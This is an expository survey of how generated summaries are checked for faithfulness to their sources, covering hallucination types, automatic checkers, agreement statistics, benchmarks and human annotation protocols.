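# Human checking of factual faithfulness in generated text, and of the claims that automatic checks cannot settle

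## Faithfulness, claims and automatic checks

Faithfulness evaluation means deciding whether a document supports the text that a program has generated from it. That text is usually a summary of a report or news article, written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The summaries tend to be fluent whether or not they are right, and recent models still hallucinate, meaning they add material that the document does not contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that tests how well models summarize supplied documents. In its October 2026 table, the latest models of four large developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Vectara's own automatic checker produced those figures, so they include any mistakes it makes. A rate that people can trust requires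 human judgment at some stage, but this is slow and expensive, so most of the practical questions are about where to use it.

### Sources, claims and two kinds of error

The source is the document or documents that the generated text should be based on. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the source contains it. A summary can therefore be true but unfaithful. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary that adds a correct fact from outside the document "accurate but inconsistent".

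The standard vocabulary for errors goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article counted as supported. The annotators sorted the unsupported words into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article names Khan only as a likely rival in the race for mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the source. Another system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, but the article did not give that date. Depending on the system, 73 to 79 percent of summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90 percent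 of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. These rates are out of date because the systems are long obsolete.

The meaning of "intrinsic error" has also drifted. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in their survey *Trust but Verify*, define it as an error that contradicts the source, which is narrower than the original meaning and would not clearly cover the Khan example. A plainer distinction is between contradicting the source and adding to it. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, asked their annotators, in roughly those terms, whether the information in an unfaithful sentence conflicted with the source or was absent from it. Current checkers also make this distinction. The one in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), built for answers that a model writes from retrieved documents, labels each claim entailed, contradicted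 or baseless.

A claim is the smallest piece of a summary that a checker can judge separately, usually a clause or a single fact. An invented example shows why the size matters. A town council's minutes record a 5-4 vote to delay a bridge repair, along with an engineer's warning that waiting will double the cost. A program produces this summary: "The council voted 5-4 to delay the bridge repair, a delay its engineer opposed. Work starts in spring."

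Those two sentences contain three claims. A reader can find the vote in the minutes but has to infer that the engineer opposed the delay. Someone who warns that waiting will double the bill probably opposes waiting, though engineers also report costs and leave the decision to the council. Nothing in the minutes supports the spring start. That claim adds to the minutes without contradicting them, whereas giving the vote as 6-3 would contradict them. If the town has in fact booked a crew for April, the spring claim is factual but still unfaithful to the minutes.

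The engineer claim is hard to judge because written standards differ on how much inference they allow. Maynez and colleagues accept whatever a reader can infer. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) requires the source to strongly imply the whole claim, so that a careful reader can reach it without assumptions or outside knowledge. The LLM instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) are stricter still. They require direct support or trivial entailment, and tell the model to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Two competent judges following different standards could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the engineer claim without either making a mistake.

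Researchers have a deeper disagreement about additions that are true but not supported by the source. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and factual, but conceded that researchers had no consensus on this. Laban and colleagues, who merged six datasets into one benchmark, counted every unsupported addition as an error. Faithfulness evaluations usually follow this second convention, which is practical because the judge needs only the source.

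The rule for turning verdicts on claims into a score for the summary changes the result a great deal. If the engineer claim passes, two of the three bridge claims have support, which gives a score of 67 percent. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) counts sentences free of error, which gives one of two, or 50 percent. The grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) fails a whole response if any claim lacks support, so the summary would score zero.

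### How automatic checkers work

Entailment models are the oldest family of automatic checks still in use. They come from natural language inference, a task in which a small model takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes adapting this task to check faithfulness, with the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. Early attempts did badly. Laban and colleagues attributed much of this to input length, because the models had learned from pairs of sentences and researchers were giving them entire documents. In their worked example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment even though nothing in the document supported its last sentence. They then scored each summary sentence against each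 document sentence separately and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and, for the unsupported sentence, 0.04.

Question-answering checks date mostly from 2020 to 2022 and are now largely out of use. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, generated questions from the summary, had a second model answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and scored how far the answers overlapped. One of their questions asks who scored a first try of the season. The answer is Kevin Sinfield according to the summary but Joel Moon according to the match report, which exposes the error. Durmus and colleagues masked a phrase in the summary, wrote a question to which that phrase was the answer, and looked for the answer in the source. In the bridge example, the question would be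 when work starts, and the minutes would have no answer. The weak point of these checks is the generated question. Maynez and colleagues tried a check of this kind and found almost no correlation with human faithfulness labels (0.04, against 0.43 for an entailment model). One garbled summary said a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The generated question asked only what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary passed because the article also gave the answer "coal".

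An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict. The simplest prompt contains the source, one sentence and a definition of "faithful", and the model returns a zero or a one. More elaborate judges first split the text and look for evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson's system extracts claims and breaks compound ones into parts. It numbers the source sentences and has the model list the numbers of those that bear on the claim. The system discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model cannot invent evidence. If no numbers remain, the claim fails. Otherwise the model assesses the evidence and returns "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". The last is for sources that are ambiguous or conflicting. The system was built for summaries that a model assembles in stages, and it repeats the search through each intermediate text back to the original.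 Song and colleagues instead ask their judge for an error type for each sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces Vectara's judge, which uses a pool of hallucinations that people have already annotated.

In 2025 and 2026 the families overlap. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, let an LLM do the splitting and leave the verdict to an entailment model small enough for a home computer. They cut the source into chunks of five sizes and give each claim *c* the score

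*score(c)* = max *P*(entailment | chunk, *c*) − max *P*(contradiction | chunk, *c*),

where each maximum runs over all the chunks. A 6-3 vote would score well below zero, because one chunk of the minutes contradicts it. The spring start would land near zero, with no chunk speaking strongly for it or against it. This beat other methods on the same modest hardware on three of four benchmarks; the comparison left out full-size commercial models.

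It is unsettled whether an LLM should also give the verdict. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted more and more errors into answers (not summaries) and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. LLM judges generally tracked the added errors less well than the other methods, and the paper recommends using an LLM to split the text into claims and an entailment model to check them. But Metropolitansky and Larson found that their LLM system did much better than three entailment-style checkers on claims from book-length summaries. The two studies used different texts, models and prompts, so neither result refutes the other.

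The newest automatic checkers are what Hobbs and Hinson call decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability and generate no text. In November 2026 they held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, "grounded factuality" being another name for faithfulness. The benchmark has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from eleven datasets, some of them summaries and many of them answers to questions. The top five averaged between 78.5 and 79.5 percent on a measure for which guessing gives 50. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored 79.5. The scores have a margin of error about two points wide, so the order of the top five means little. Even at these scores, checkers still get many claims wrong, and some kinds of claim more often than others.

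### Counting errors and measuring agreement

Suppose a checker has judged 100 claims and careful people have established the right answer for each. The counts are invented.

| | Claim is unsupported | Claim is supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Checker passes it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 15 of 25, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Raising one usually lowers the other. Metropolitansky and Larson's system stops searching and fails a claim after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. On the book summaries, with that number set to one, recall was 86.5 percent and precision was 44.1 percent. With it set to three, recall fell to 70.8 percent and precision rose to 75.6 percent.

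Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a checker when errors are rare. The checker in the table is right on 85 claims of 100, but a program that passed everything would be right on 80 and find no errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, for example, compared candidate LLM judges with human ratings on 320 responses, about four-fifths of them grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9 percent, but its F1 score on ungrounded responses, which combines precision and recall, was among the worst, at under 25 out of 100.

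Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the LLM-AggreFact scores, is therefore preferred. It averages the share of supported claims passed (70 of 80 in the table) and the share of unsupported claims caught (15 of 20), which comes to 81 percent. But it can still hide differences in the kinds of errors models make. On a sample of nearly 3,000 claims, Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models each passed about 89 percent of the supported claims and caught about 67 percent of the unsupported ones, while a general-purpose model scored about 80 percent on both. All three were within two points of each other on balanced accuracy, although the decision models missed many more of the unsupported claims.

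People's labels need a measure as well, and there is often no established right answer to hold them against. What evaluators can measure is agreement. Read the same table as the work of two annotators, one on the rows and one on the columns. They agree on 85 claims. Some of that is luck: the row annotator flags 25 percent of claims and the column annotator 20 percent, so if both flagged at random at those rates they would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65 percent. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the pair achieved:

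κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is why it is common in crowdsourced work. For this table, alpha is also 0.57.

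Values well below 1 are normal here. Wang and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.51 for summaries that stay close to the article's wording and 0.34 for freer ones. Both statistics also fall when errors are rare. If two annotators each flagged 10 claims out of 100, and 3 of the flagged claims were the same, they would agree on 86 claims but have a kappa of 0.22. A low value can result from careless annotators, a hard task or a small number of errors.

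### The order of the process

An evaluation that uses both programs and people has six steps: split, check, route, judge, review, and estimate. For the bridge summary, splitting gives the three claims, and the checker scores each one against the minutes. Suppose it confidently passes the claim about the vote, flags the one about the spring start, and gives the one about the engineer a middling score. The routing step determines, for each claim, whether the automatic verdict stands or a person must judge. Here the engineer claim would go to an annotator, who gives the first human verdict. Because annotators also miss errors, an adjudicator then reviews the claims where earlier judgments conflict and settles them.

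Counting flags does not show how many errors the whole collection of summaries contains. The checker in the table flagged 25 of 100 claims, although the 100 contained only 20 errors, and it passed 5 of those errors. To estimate how many errors the checker misses, evaluators have people label an audit sample, a random draw from the claims it passed. They may also group claims with similar automatic scores into strata and sample each stratum separately, so that more of the labels go to claims whose scores are least certain.

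## Which claims automatic checks handle poorly

An automatic check can fail to settle a claim for three reasons. First, the evidence may be scattered over many pages of the source or never stated outright, so someone has to read the source closely enough to put it together. Second, the claim may rest on knowledge that the source does not contain. Someone then has to look the fact up, and the evaluators need a rule on whether true additions count as errors. Third, reasonable readers may disagree about what the text implies, as they might about the engineer in the bridge example. One more reader cannot settle such a claim, but a group of readers can show how opinion is split.

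### Scattered or implied evidence

Book summaries are the clearest case, because one claim can depend on events hundreds of pages apart. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to check summaries of novels they had already read for enjoyment, which avoided paying for reading time. Nearly all of the 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, summarized the books in February 2024, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations where they could. They spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 for it, for a total of $5,200, or $40 a summary.

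The annotators rated 91 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, against 69 to 78 percent for the other models. The researchers then sorted 205 unfaithful claims by the kind of reasoning that refuted them. About half (50.2 percent) took indirect reasoning to refute, 36.8 percent conflicted with the book directly, 7.2 percent were matters of subjective judgment, and 5.7 percent depended on information from outside the book. One claim that took indirect reasoning was that a character stirs up tension with a palace server. The annotator rejected it because the scene only shows someone being protective, and nothing in the book implies tension.

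LLM judges did badly on these claims. Kim and colleagues tested them on 723 claims from seven of the shorter books. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.58 on unfaithful claims. Its F1 score on faithful claims was 0.955, but only 69 of the 723 claims were unfaithful, so a program that labeled every claim faithful would have scored 0.95.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.39 on unfaithful claims when given the whole book, 0.25 when given five passages found by keyword search, and only 0.26 when given the quotations that the annotators had picked out. Many of these quotations were too short to make sense to anyone who did not know the book. For example, they referred to characters as "he" or "she", while the claims used names. One annotator could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved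 it. The annotators relied mainly on having read the whole book, and a short excerpt does not give a model or another annotator the same knowledge. Their labels are not perfect either. A second reader labelled 115 of the claims and agreed with the first on 91 percent (kappa 0.62).

*LongNovel* (2026), published in August, tests newer judges than Claude 3 Opus on summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The sources run from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and half of the 600 test summaries count as hallucinated. On the longest sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67 percent, GPT-5.2-chat 74 percent and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83 percent. Each figure is based on 100 summaries, and the confidence intervals are 15 to 18 points wide. On the shortest sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 75.5 percent, and DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly worse, at 78.5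 percent, so length alone no longer makes every model do badly. The decision models that led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026 are newer still, but their scores are averaged over all kinds of claim and do not show how well they handle scattered evidence.

These scores are not directly comparable with the ones from *FABLES*. The judges in *LongNovel* give one verdict on a whole summary, so a judge that notices one error out of three gets full credit. LLMs also inserted many of the errors on purpose, for instance by changing names, numbers or causes, and a panel of models labelled much of the rest. A changed name is probably easier to catch than a wrong idea of what a character wants. Two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, with a faulty summary and a clean one side by side. The judges' mistakes do look familiar, though. Some models failed to connect a series of actions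 or lines of dialogue with a correct general statement. Others flagged a summary merely because it used different words from the novel.

Checking a summary in smaller pieces does not reliably help. *LongNovel* also tried matching short segments of each summary with the most similar parts of the novel and passing the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3's score fell from 68 percent to 51 with this method, while GPT-5.2-chat's rose from 81 to 83. The likely explanation is that small error rates add up. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of accurate segments, and its mistakes are independent, an accurate summary of 20 segments has only a 36 percent chance of passing.

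A model that performs poorly on novels can still be useful for ordinary summaries. *Averaging Bias* found that Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on only 10 to 14 percent of the sentences in 100 summaries of about five sentences each, depending on the benchmark. *LongNovel* found that the same model's balanced accuracy was between 57 and 60 percent at every length. Part of this gap comes from the different measures, since a verdict on a whole summary leaves more room for error than a verdict on one sentence.

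Claims about shorter sources can also need several steps of reasoning. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort claims into those that a program could check directly against the text and those that required inference. Small entailment-style models checked the direct claims, and GPT-4o wrote out and tested a chain of reasoning for the others. Average balanced accuracy over five datasets, four of them of summaries, was 74.6 percent, but it fell to 67.2 percent when the system treated every claim as directly checkable. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a small trained checker that doesn't sort claims this way, averaged 76.1 percent on the same data. Inference clearly matters to this system, but sorting claims in advance may not be the best way to provide it.

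Sometimes the information a checker lacks is elsewhere in the summary. A checker that reads only the sentence "Its body is made of titanium" cannot identify which phone it describes. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces test sets of sentences like this one. On summaries of city council meetings, ClearCheck-8B, which judges each sentence in isolation, had a balanced accuracy of 66 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 90 percent, and a small model trained to use the preceding sentences scored 92. The meeting test set includes only sentences on which four LLMs, including GPT-4.1, gave the same answer, so it leaves out the most contentious ones. Even so, evaluators can probably solve most of this problem without human checkers by giving the automatic checker more of the summary.

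Yin and colleagues got much worse results on Hover, a dataset of claims (not summaries) that require a checker to combine several facts. All eight checkers they compared, including GPT-4.1, had a balanced accuracy between 49 and 56 percent. Scores this similar may be due as much to the dataset as to the checkers.

### Knowledge from outside the source

Many additions to a source are true, and readers may even welcome them. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in 660 summaries that ten models wrote of 66 short texts. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if the text clearly did not support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic did, so that a reader would accept it. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradicted the text or were neither supported by it nor true. The annotators used "questionable"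 for cases that people might classify differently.

The best-ranked model depended on whether benign additions counted as hallucinations. GPT-4o had the lowest rate when only unwanted hallucinations counted, at 39 percent of its summaries, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest when every label counted, at 62 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fourth place to a tie for seventh because the worst problem in about a fifth of its summaries was a benign addition. All of these rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose texts whose summaries were hard to judge.

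Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, objected that "benign" depends too much on what each reader finds acceptable. They replaced it with a test in which annotators judge whether the document implies the sentence by itself or only in combination with outside facts. Their seven labels appear below with the share of sentences that received each.

| Label | When it applies | Share |
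|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence, but part of it has no direct equivalent | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The document implies the sentence only in combination with outside facts | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside facts support the sentence, and the document does not contradict it | 12% |
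| Contradicting | The document contradicts the sentence | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | The sentence has several readings that deserve different labels | under 1% |
| No-Fact | The sentence makes no factual statement, such as an offer to say more | the rest |

In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. To a golf fan this is a paraphrase, since the jacket is the winner's prize, but other readers would have to look it up. The two annotators, both graduate students, searched the web for cases like this and had to cite a reliable page whenever they used the label. A human checker can therefore record which outside fact a claim needs and where to find it.

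The dataset has 2,044 sentences. Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from *FaithBench* and added newer summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. The documents were chosen for their difficulty, so the 9 percent for Out-Dependent sentences may overstate the share in ordinary material. About 6 percent of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, while 16 percent were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Its error rate would be about 6 percent if Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences were all accepted, and about 22 percent if they were all rejected.

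As a checker, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5 percent and detected 71 percent of the unfaithful sentences. Giving it the web pages that the annotators had saved raised these figures only slightly, to 83.6 and 72 percent. DeepSeek V3 detected 21 percent. These scores exclude the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. They may also overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because the annotators rechecked labels when any of five models, including GPT-5, disagreed with them.

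When Ding and colleagues had the models use the full set of labels, every model missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences and usually classed them as faithful. The researchers suspect that the models use outside knowledge without detecting that it is missing from the document. A checker with outside knowledge of green jackets may therefore pass the sentence about the Masters. Automatic verdicts were more reliable on the easy sentences, which were the majority. GPT-5, when given the web pages, labelled over 60 percent of sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4 percent of those were hallucinations.

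Clinical notes depend even more on outside knowledge, because doctors are expected to translate a patient's complaints into medical terms and a likely diagnosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, April 2026) compared two LLM judges on model-written notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. The paper does not name the model used for either judge. A strict judge, prompted to flag anything not directly stated, found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2 percent. A judge that allowed reasonable medical inferences found 9.1 percent, close to the human annotators' 10.4 percent. The paper attributes the higher figure mostly to a flaw in strict evaluation.

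The examples support this only in part. The paper lists ten claims from one conversation that the strict judge flagged and the other accepted. Five are rewordings, such as "emesis" for vomiting, or "lisinopril" where the patient gave the brand name Zestril. The strict judge was wrong to flag these, because the meaning is the same. The other five add something. One is a possible referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist. This is standard care, but the doctor never mentioned it, so the note records a plan the doctor did not make. Accepting this claim requires a looser definition of hallucination. The other judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient's vital signs were normal, although the conversation contains no vital signs.

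So the fall from 35 to 9 percent reflects both corrected mistakes and a changed standard, and the paper does not show how much each contributed. The second judge could also consult medical reference data and look for evidence in every section of the facts drawn from the conversation, and its instructions told it to choose "hallucinated" only as a last resort. Its result was close to the human average, but that does not prove it was right about individual claims, since it may have flagged different ones. A clinician could decide whether each inference is sound, but the evaluators would still need to decide beforehand whether a sound inference belongs in the note.

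### Claims without a single right label

Specialists disagree about some claims even after discussing them. In *FaithBench*, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the clear-cut labels, "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign cases were counted as consistent.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* labels under 1 percent of sentences Ambiguous, but that label covers only sentences that can be read in more than one way, so the figure does not show that such disputes are rare. In one example, a factory moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007", and the document supports the sentence only if the date belongs to the protests rather than the move. The engineer claim in the bridge example has a clear meaning, and the dispute is over whether a warning about costs is enough to imply opposition. Under the scheme of Ding and colleagues,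 an annotator would have to choose between Implicitly-Supported and Fabricated, and the final label would not record the disagreement.

Disputed labels also make the scores of automatic checkers harder to interpret. The best checker in *FaithBench*, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 58 percent, largely because of how Bao and colleagues chose the material. They kept texts for which five detectors had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When two detectors disagree, one must be wrong, so this selection pulls their scores toward chance. The result therefore does not measure how checkers perform on ordinary summaries.

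The borderline labels account for some of the rest. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* left out the benign and questionable summaries and used the majority's label instead of the most severe one. GPT-4o's score then rose from 56 to 62.5 percent with nearly the same prompt. The best model without human examples, o3-mini-high, scored 69 percent. Its score rose to 84 percent when its prompt included human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article, which in effect showed it which standard to apply. Even with these annotations, it rejected about half of the borderline summaries (34 of 84 benign and 38 of 67 questionable).

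Evaluators can also keep the disagreement in the data instead of forcing a single label. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, did this with short hotel highlights that an LLM had written from longer descriptions. Highlights often contain phrases such as "a local gem", which no description can strictly support and which the researchers did not count as errors. About 20 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers calculated the share who saw a hallucination. They then measured how closely automatic scores ranked the highlights in the same order as the human share. Simple word overlap with the description had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean an identical order. ModernBERT, a recent entailment model, scored 0.67, while an older entailment model scored only 0.08.

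Word overlap probably does well here because highlights stay close to the wording of the description. It would miss an added or removed "not" in almost any text. Schmidtová and colleagues also describe LLM judges as unreliable, but they tested them on a different task, marking the exact words in error in 496 highlights. The study therefore does not show that word overlap beats an LLM at the same task. For hotels with longer descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 errors, while two sets of human annotators marked 176 and 154. Asking the models to be more lenient led them to mark even more. The other judges marked fewer errors than the humans, with Gemma 3 marking 85 and o3-mini very few.

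The human labels for that second task were also poor. Only 24 percent of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and when in-house specialists reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors. The researchers suspect that people marked information as wrong when they could not find it quickly in a long description.

Disagreement between annotators is weak evidence that a claim has two defensible answers, since some of them may have overlooked a sentence. Bao and colleagues had a way to separate the two cases. Their annotators first worked alone, then discussed their differences. Agreement was sometimes as low as zero in the first round and rose considerably after discussion, so many of the early disputes probably came from missed details. Annotators who remained confident could keep their labels. Disputes that remain after such a discussion are the best candidates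 for claims with no single right label.

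## How people are asked to judge a summary

Researchers who ask people to judge summaries have to decide how much text each judgment covers, how to word the question, which answers to allow, and whom to hire. They often leave these decisions undocumented. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people judge the long summaries. Of those, 9 published their instructions or interface, and 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

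### Whole summaries or single claims

Most of the 44 papers (37) asked for one judgment on the entire summary, and six asked about smaller pieces, such as sentences. Krishna and colleagues compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and the rest of biomedical articles from the PubMed database. In the first approach, three annotators rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 0 to 5 for the articles. In the second, the researchers cut the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produced clauses. Three other annotators then answered yes or no to whether the source supported each clause. The score for a summary is the mean of one annotator's labels:

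*F*(summary) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*c*),

where *n* is the number of clauses and *F*(*c*) is 1 if the annotator finds clause *c* supported and 0 otherwise. This is the rule that gives the bridge summary 67 percent if the engineer claim passes.

The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators who scored the same summary, in points out of 100.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause labels |
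|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed articles, with models barred from copying six words in a row | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging, because mistakes on separate clauses tend to cancel out. If an annotator mislabels clauses at random 10 percent of the time, the score for a 20-clause summary will have a standard deviation of only about 7 points. Two annotators can also reach the same score by rejecting different clauses. Even so, all three annotators gave the same label to 82 percent of the story clauses and 74 percent of the PubMed clauses.

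Differences between the two sets of results may partly reflect how the tasks were run. Different people did each task, and only the clause annotators saw highlighted passages from the source, although a separate test found that highlights hardly affected accuracy. Both approaches ranked the summarization systems in the same order. Clause labels mainly help by giving more precise estimates from the same number of summaries and showing where each error is. Labelling every clause takes more work, but labelling a random half gives a similar ranking of summaries.

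Most benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but annotators who give the whole summary a single label may approve one that is mostly right. *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tests for this by having five LLM judges label every sentence as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then taking both the minimum and the mean of the labels. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the result 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three gets 0.67. If people apply the strict rule and the LLM labels are accurate enough, the human label should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

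The test covers four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) and AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) are parts of LLM-AggreFact. DiverSumm has summaries of longer documents, and the fourth is the summarization part of *HaluEval* (2023). The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge. The last column comes from a manual review of summaries that had passed as faithful although all five judges had flagged the same sentence or sentences.

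| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

HaluEval and AggreFact-Other have the clearest results of the benchmarks but are the least informative about how people judge summaries. No annotator labelled the HaluEval summaries. HaluEval treats the reference summaries of news articles as faithful and takes its false summaries from a model prompted to write them. The 89 percent therefore shows that the reference summaries contain errors, including stray links and web page text, not that annotators missed them. In AggreFact-Other, a manual check of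 25 texts found that 54 percent of the "sentences" were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only 4 percent of the texts mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and the mean and the minimum differ only for mixed texts.

Results on the other two benchmarks are mixed, and the LLM judges may be partly responsible. When a judge wrongly flags one sentence of a good summary, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean falls only a little, so the judges' mistakes favour the mean. *Averaging Bias* calculates that, for AggreFact-CNN, the test can tolerate mistakes on up to 17.5 percent of sentences. The judges' estimated error rates are 12 to 16 percent, but these estimates come from only 25 summaries, and all five confidence intervals extend past the limit.

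Only about 580 of the 1,580 summaries in AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm come from datasets in which people rated the summary as a whole. For most of the rest, annotators marked errors in words or sentences, and a rule later turned their marks into one label for the whole summary. If one of these summaries was labeled faithful despite an error, the annotators probably missed the error.

The evidence that annotators average is weaker than the paper's title implies, but the whole-summary labels may still be unreliable. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels came from averaging, so a small lead doesn't rule out a large bias. The manual review also found real errors in summaries that people had approved, whether or not averaging was the cause.

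The paper then repeats the test on about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled one at a time. An LLM broke each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the mean again did better than the minimum for all five judges on both datasets. One approved sentence said that a resolution had passed with unanimous support, where the source said only that "the ayes have it". The manual review confirmed only 9 of 20 such cases, so false alarms probably explain part of the result. Still, a sentence can be too large a unit to judge at once. The first sentence of the bridge summary contains two claims, and an annotator who has just found the 5-4 vote in the minutes might easily approve the claim about the engineer's opposition too.

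### Ratings, rankings and grades of error

A yes/no answer suits a single claim. For whole summaries, researchers have mostly used ratings; the alternative is to have people compare several summaries. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tried both in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They took 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with four models' summaries of each article. Some workers rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, while others picked the most and least consistent of an article's four summaries, a method called best-worst scaling.

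The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for individual summaries. It also shows split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the models' scores from one half of the annotations and their scores from the other half.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
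| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, plus the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, most summaries got a 4 or a 5 on the five-point scale, so the ratings did little to distinguish the models. Choosing a best and a worst summary forced workers to look for differences. The XSum summaries varied more in quality, and ratings worked about as well as rankings for them. Individual workers were not very consistent. When 43 of them repeated their work a week later, their ratings changed by 0.92 points on average.

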